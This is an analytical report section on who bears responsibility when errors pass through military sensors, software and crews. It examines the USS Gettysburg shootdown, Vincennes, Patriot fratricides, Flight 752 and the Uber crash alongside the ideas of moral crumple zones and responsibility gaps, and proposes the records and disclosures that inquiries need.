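"Who was responsible?" can be a question about causes, about duties, or about what people owe afterwards, and an official inquiry may give one answer to all of these. Devitt (2022), in *Bad, Mad, and Cooked*, a chapter on people who work with military AI, lists five kinds of responsibility: causal, moral, legal, the responsibility that comes with a role, and trustworthiness. For an error that passes along a chain of sensors, software and people, four questions are more practical:

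- Where did a representation first differ from ground truth?
- Whose different action would have prevented the harm?
- Who had both the duty and the means to check?
- Who owes an explanation, a punishment or compensation?

Different parties may be responsible for the same error in different ways. Engineers may have written the faulty software, a watch officer may have had the duty to notice the fault, and a government may owe money to the victims' families even if nobody under its command broke a rule.

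### The four questions applied to the Gettysburg

At least two errors contributed to the Gettysburg's false picture. The ship's IFF intermittently failed to show friendly replies, a software problem that the Navy later found across its fleet. Separately, people aboard came to believe that every friendly jet had landed, and nobody has publicly identified who made that mistake first.

According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, investigators found that people on watch across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. The captain could have held fire, the outgoing watch could have warned its replacements about the IFF, and the strike group's staff could have confirmed how many jets were still in the air. The finding helps in designing safeguards, but it covers too many people to settle who deserves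 blame.

Fewer people are answerable for the error if we count only those who had both the duty and the means to check. The captain had the duty, but he was less able to check that night than in the preceding weeks. TWZ quotes the investigators' view that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had "constrained" him. Any operator who knew about the IFF fault and handed over without mentioning it had a clear duty to report it and could have done so in one sentence.

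The investigators also found that the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped the second shot. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain, told Task & Purpose that superiors must override orders that could be wrong or dangerous. But the two launches came so close together that the admiral probably didn't have time to intervene unless somebody told him at once.

The Navy has been least open about how it held people accountable. Investigators found fault throughout the chain of command, including too much reliance on the ship's technology, but blamed the captain most, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). A senior officer told reporters that "accountability actions were taken across all the operators involved" and saw no obligation to publish them. The word "operators" leaves it unclear whether anyone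 was held accountable for the software, or for sending the ship into combat with it.

The captain left the ship in January 2025, but probably not as a punishment. Several reports say the Navy "relieved" him, which can mean either a dismissal or an ordinary handover. Officials said the change of command was on schedule, according to Military.com's *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025), and The Washington Times reports that he had served a standard two-year tour.

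Compensation was hardly an issue, because both aviators survived without serious injury. They would have had little chance in court anyway, because the Supreme Court's 1950 decision in *Feres v. United States* generally bars members of the American armed forces from suing their government over injuries connected with their service. The Navy spent money on Aegis repairs, which also raises the question of whether the manufacturers should have paid.

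### Punishment and payment after each incident

| Incident | Probable entry point | Who fired or steered | Publicly known discipline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | IFF reply matched to the wrong aircraft | Crew, on the captain's order | None |
| Tornado, 2003 | Patriot's broad missile criteria | Battery crew | None |
| F/A-18, 2003 | False or mislabelled missile track | Battery crew | None |
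| McCain, 2017 | Unnoticed transfer of steering | Bridge crew | Two convictions, several senior officers dismissed |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Launcher misaligned with north | Launcher's operator | Ten convictions |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | IFF fault, and belief that all jets had landed | Crew, on the captain's order | Withheld |

The Vincennes inquiry recommended no discipline, and Admiral Crowe said that Captain Rogers "did what his nation expected of him". The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, withdrew a proposed letter of censure for one officer, who had not adequately verified the information he passed to the captain. The officer sounds like Rogers's air warfare adviser, whose console showed the aircraft climbing. If so, the only penalty proposed was for someone who had both the duty and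 the means to check the information.

When Congress held hearings in 1988 on compensating the families, few members seemed sympathetic, according to Time, and the committee's chairman pointed out that Iran was still holding American hostages. Iran then sued at the International Court of Justice. Under a 1996 settlement, the United States paid the families of the 248 Iranians killed $61.8 million, an average of about $249,000 for each death, without admitting legal liability.

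No known discipline followed either Patriot shootdown, despite the Army board's recommendation to reprimand the tactical director.

The McCain's captain was first charged with negligent homicide, but in 2018 he pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty, received a reprimand, forfeited some pay and agreed to retire. A chief petty officer responsible for training sailors on the touch-screen steering controls also pleaded guilty and lost a rank, but nobody stood trial for the controls' design. The Navy dismissed the admiral commanding the Seventh Fleet and other senior officers after this and other accidents in 2017.

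In April 2023 an Iranian military court convicted ten people over Flight 752. It sentenced the launcher's commander to at least ten years and the other nine to between one and three. Iran had offered $150,000 for each victim. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom took Iran to the International Court of Justice in July 2023, arguing that it had failed both to prevent the shootdown and to investigate and prosecute it fairly. Their case is against the state, so it can cover the failures of command that Iran's inquiry left out.

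Blame did not consistently fall where the error entered the chain, since nobody is known to have answered for Patriot's criteria or for the Aegis faults. Rank explains little about who was penalized either, because Rogers kept his command while the McCain's captain lost his career. In Iran, the last person to act received the heaviest penalty, but the Patriot crews received none.

The outcomes fit better with whether someone had broken a rule. The Vincennes and Patriot crews fired under rules that allowed self-defence. The McCain's captain admitted neglecting his duty, and the Iranian operator fired without permission. If this pattern holds more widely, the people who write overly permissive rules will rarely answer for them, because following the rules protects everyone below them. But these are only six incidents in two countries, and the Gettysburg's penalties are unknown.

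The US Navy also seems quicker to remove captains for collisions than for mistaken shots. It dismissed the captain of the carrier Harry S. Truman about a week after a collision in February 2025 that caused no serious injuries. The US Navy's *Navy Relieves USS Truxtun Commanding Officer* (2026) announced another captain's removal 11 days after a collision. In both cases the official reason was a "loss of confidence", which does not require proof of an offence. A navy may hesitate to remove captains as readily for mistaken shots, for fear that they would become too slow to defend their ships.

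### What a commander can fairly answer for

Command responsibility in international criminal law is narrower than the naval tradition that a captain answers for everything aboard. Commanders are guilty of their subordinates' crimes only if they knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. An honest misidentification is usually not a crime, so this doctrine rarely applies to the incidents in this report.

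The naval tradition of holding the captain answerable is practical because it gives one person with real authority a strong reason to ask about faults before a fight. It is less fair when the captain could not have discovered the fault, which is why the weeks of IFF trouble count against the Gettysburg's captain more than what he did in the last minute.

Devitt cites a related argument by Miller, who holds that commanders must understand a weapon's purpose, abilities and limits, and must restrict where and for how long it operates. The 2003 order to keep Patriot launchers on standby was a restriction of this kind, but it failed because the system was in automatic mode. A commander can therefore meet the duty to impose limits and still be surprised by how the machine applies them.

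### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish, who studies the social effects of technology, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system and its makers.

Devitt's main civilian example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 as she walked a bicycle across a road. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the driver, who had been on her phone, grabbed the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact. A year earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which removed the colleague who might have noticed the driver's distraction.

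Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. Devitt incorrectly says that a judge found the driver solely liable, but the outcome was still unbalanced. Uber could have predicted the driver's lapse, because decades of research had shown that people's attention drifts when they monitor a machine that rarely fails.

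The idea only partly fits the Vincennes case. Time reported suspicions in Washington that officials had leaked the findings of "human error" to deflect criticism from Aegis, and quoted a congressional aide as saying, "The Navy has to protect the Aegis." The official report cleared Aegis and attributed the mistakes to the crew, but no crew member was punished.

Flight 752 is a harder case because the operator controlled the launch and could have waited for permission. Even so, Iran's focus on the launcher's crew drew attention away from their command. An operator can deserve punishment and still take blame that belongs to others, so proving his guilt does not settle who else was responsible.

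Devitt distinguishes three kinds of soldier in a unit that harms civilians. "Bad apples" kill civilians deliberately, and "mad apples" have lost the ability to make sound decisions. "Cooked apples" are good soldiers whose organisation has put them where they cannot decide well, for instance by surrounding them with software that pushes them to agree with it. Some cooked apples become "moral crumple zones", meaning they are blamed for failures they had little control over. Others blame themselves too much for their part in a system they could not change.

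In Devitt's view, people are morally responsible only if they were free to decide, knew the situation and were able to act. Someone who was misinformed is not to blame unless they avoided learning more. This would excuse a new operator on the Gettysburg whom nobody had told about the IFF fault, but it would not so easily excuse an officer who had heard about the fault for weeks and never asked whether it was fixed.

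Devitt suggests finding such problems before deployment by asking operators when they felt responsible for a decision, when they stopped feeling responsible, and what changed. In a trial, armed forces could ask crews these questions after an exercise. The answers would show how crews experience the work, but a crew may not feel responsible for a label it had a duty to check.

### The responsibility gap

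In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can act in ways their makers and users do not foresee or control, so that blaming those people would be unjust. He called the result a responsibility gap. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. He argued that neither the programmer, the commander nor the machine itself could fairly answer for a wrongful killing, and that using such weapons is therefore wrong.

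Few of the cases here contain a gap of this kind. Tests before the war had shown that Patriot tended to misclassify aircraft. At Minab, if the reports are right, people had entered the old record, noted the correction and bypassed the warnings. In both cases somebody could have foreseen the error, but the organisations did not give the job of correcting it to anyone who would do it.

In *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind*, Walker-Munro and Assaad (2022) describe a hypothetical case in which a pilot attacks a convoy because sensor drones have assessed the vehicles as military. The drones misread their data, and the vehicles were carrying refugees. If the drones' software had passed every reasonable test and then failed in a way nobody could have predicted, it would be hard to blame the pilot or the programmers for that mistake.

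But someone chose to send an unpredictable system to judge convoys. Merel Noorman and Deborah Johnson, who are among the critics of the idea of a responsibility gap, argue that people, rather than the technology, decide how to divide responsibility when they hand tasks to a machine. Walker-Munro and Assaad also separate criminal liability, which can lead to prison, from civil liability, which usually leads to compensation. A state can still compensate the refugees' families even if nobody is guilty enough to punish.

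Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller proposed that regulators set a tolerable failure rate and hold people to it, much as they do for other dangerous technology. If the limit for Patriot had been one friendly aircraft shot down per 100,000 sorties, the expected number over the 41,000 sorties of the 2003 war would have been 0.4. Patriot shot down two, but a system that met the limit exactly would still have shot down two or more about one time in 16 by chance. A war may therefore give too few events to prove a breach, and most of the evidence would have to come from testing.

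### A commander who sees only symbols

In *Preserving a combat commander's moral agency*, Hew asks whether a badly designed system could leave a commander unfit to be praised or blamed at all. He starts from John Searle's thought experiment about a man in a closed room who knows no Chinese. The man receives cards with Chinese symbols, finds the correct replies in a rulebook, and passes them out without understanding any of it. Hew compares him to a commander who reacts to symbols on a screen by rote.

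Hew, a researcher in Australia's defence department, derives two conditions that a commander must meet to be a moral agent. The commander must think about what the information means and must be able to find out whether it is true. The second condition matters especially for sensors such as radar, which present an inferred object instead of a view that a person could judge directly. Hew says that failing either condition is grounds for denying that the commander is a moral agent, but that meeting both may not be enough to establish it.

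His two examples from the Vincennes are the misplaced military IFF reply and Rogers's question about track 4474. The question lost its meaning when a crew member treated it as four digits to type in.

These examples do not show that Rogers lacked moral agency. The doubtful story about 4474 concerns a crew member, and Hew concedes it is extremely difficult to tell whether someone is processing symbols without thought. Rogers delayed firing because the aircraft was emitting no radar signals, which suggests he was thinking about what the symbols meant. He could also have asked his adviser to read the altitude from a console. In Hew's account, a commander remains accountable if he can check the sensors and chooses not to.

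The condition about checking is also too demanding if one person must meet it alone. No captain can personally test every radar and transponder, so the means to check must include asking technicians who know. Some of the Gettysburg's crew had that knowledge, but it did not reach the people who needed it. Hew's argument then supports designing better fault reports as well as better screens.

Language models complicate his other condition. A commander who reads a fluent explanation may seem to be thinking about its meaning, but Devitt warns that such explanations can persuade people while leaving out the model's limits. The commander could understand every sentence and still have no way to tell whether the explanation was true.

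Hew doesn't say who becomes responsible when a commander is not responsible. It could be the people who designed, approved or built the system, but he knows of no established way to divide responsibility among them. He tentatively suggests that for some systems it should be possible at any moment to name who is responsible and for what.

### The objection that everyone escapes

Critics of these systemic explanations reply that if a whole organisation is responsible, each member can blame another. Helen Nissenbaum, whom Devitt cites, called this the problem of many hands in her 1996 work on computers. The strongest example is the Black Hawk shootdown of 1994, which killed 26 people. The Air Force court-martialled only one person for the deaths, an officer on the radar aircraft, and a military jury acquitted him.

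The American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 killed 42 people. Of the 16 personnel involved, 12 received penalties ranging from removal from command to retraining. Devitt cites the case as one in which nobody at a higher level took responsibility for the system that led to the attack. A footnote in Devitt's chapter weakens that claim by reporting that the 12 included a general. But Médecins Sans Frontières asked who in the chain of command was ultimately responsible and never received an answer, so the problem of many hands remained despite the penalties.

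A person's responsibility does not shrink as more people share it. If an operator fails to report a fault and an admiral fails to ask about it, each has neglected a whole duty. The objection that sharing dilutes responsibility is strongest when nobody assigned the duties beforehand, because an inquiry must then invent them and each person can reasonably deny having had them. At Minab, a written rule on who confirms that the record is still current would have assigned that duty to someone before the strike.

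Some harms come from policy rather than neglect. Neta Crawford, whose work Devitt draws on, separates genuine accidents from civilian deaths that result regularly from an organisation's rules, training and procedures. She thinks military organisations should count as moral agents. An organisation can't feel guilt, and a fine on a ministry falls on taxpayers, but the organisation can publish an explanation, pay families and change a rule, which a disgraced operator can't do on its behalf.

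### What law and policy require

The law of armed conflict concentrates on the people who choose and approve an attack. Article 57 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires them to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to cancel the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. When in doubt about a building normally used for civilian purposes, such as a school, they must presume it is civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions, and its law of war manual has included a similar presumption since 2023.

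The word "feasible" is difficult to interpret. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol, it declared that commanders must be judged on information from all sources reasonably available to them at the time. By that standard, the 2019 note about the Minab school might not count as available, but a commander who bypassed the alerts about outdated intelligence would find that decision much harder to justify. Devitt adds that under a presumption of civilian status, the outcome depends entirely on the quality of the data that can overturn it.

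These rules protect civilians but give no similar protection to a country's own pilots. The duties that mattered on the Gettysburg came from the Navy's regulations, procedures and rules of engagement, which the Navy interprets and enforces itself.

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023, sets American policy on autonomous weapons. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", realistic testing, trained operators, and controls that clearly show the system's status. Those who authorise, direct or operate such weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the directive exempts from this review some supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attack.

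A program that recommends targets for people to approve is not an autonomous weapon under the directive, because it does not select and engage targets by itself. Maven, as described in the reports on Minab, would therefore fall largely outside these reviews, although whoever approves the strike still has a duty to verify the target. The requirement for feedback on a system's status would have been just as useful in that case.

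### The records an inquiry needs

| Record | What it can establish | Problem in an earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data and received messages | Whether the input was already false | Iran published no raw data on the launcher's bearing |
| Software or model version, its instructions and the database on that day | Whether the same input produces the same error | The Pentagon has since replaced Maven's AI model |
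| Contents of each person's display | Whether the correct data were visible | Investigators could not reconstruct Rogers's screen |
| Voice circuits | Who repeated whom | Nobody recorded the Vincennes's internal circuits |
| Known faults, with the time and names of those told | Who had the means to check | The Gettysburg's new watch did not know about the IFF |

What a system records affects who gets blamed for an error. Palantir advertises that its AI platform for defence keeps a secure digital record of what operators and the AI do, but Devitt found that the company's public material did not explain how an operator could verify the AI's answers. If a log records a person's approval in detail but the evidence behind it poorly, that person will look like the source of the error.

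Who holds the records also matters. Under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the country where a civil aircraft crashes normally leads the safety investigation, so Iran led the investigation of Flight 752, which its own forces had shot down. According to Radio Farda, a Persian-language broadcaster, the association of victims' families has announced that Annex 13 will be amended after six and a half years of campaigning.

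### Candour and punishment

Under Annex 13, the sole purpose of a safety investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. American law keeps NTSB accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, and the US armed forces can promise confidentiality to witnesses in safety investigations, which they run separately from legal ones. A sailor who expects a court-martial has good reason to deny having heard about a broken IFF, even though the next crew may need to know about it.

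Secrecy can also discourage candour, because people who see no result from an inquiry may stop trusting it enough to tell the truth. The Gettysburg's near miss and the ejection became public partly through accounts that aircrew had shared privately and someone else had posted online. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes the investigators' explanation that the aircrew were upset because nobody seemed to be correcting the problem or being held accountable.

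Commanders' influence over military justice adds to the distrust. Commanders usually choose the jurors and approve plea deals, and the lawyers and judges often depend on the same service for their careers. ProPublica reports that Admiral John Richardson, then the Navy's most senior officer, faced repeated accusations of trying to influence the outcome of the inquiry into the 2017 destroyer collisions. In 2019 the Navy dropped its criminal charges against two officers from the Fitzgerald, the other destroyer. Public anger had created pressure for convictions, which made fair trials harder to hold.

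After fire destroyed the Bonhomme Richard, the U.S. Navy published a breakdown of 27 disciplinary decisions by type, including six guilty findings in non-judicial hearings and six cases with no action. It could publish the same breakdown for the Gettysburg, and add the level of command for each decision, without releasing names or confidential testimony. Aircrew could then see whether the Navy had penalized only the crew at the cruiser's consoles or also the people who sent the ship to sea with a failing IFF.
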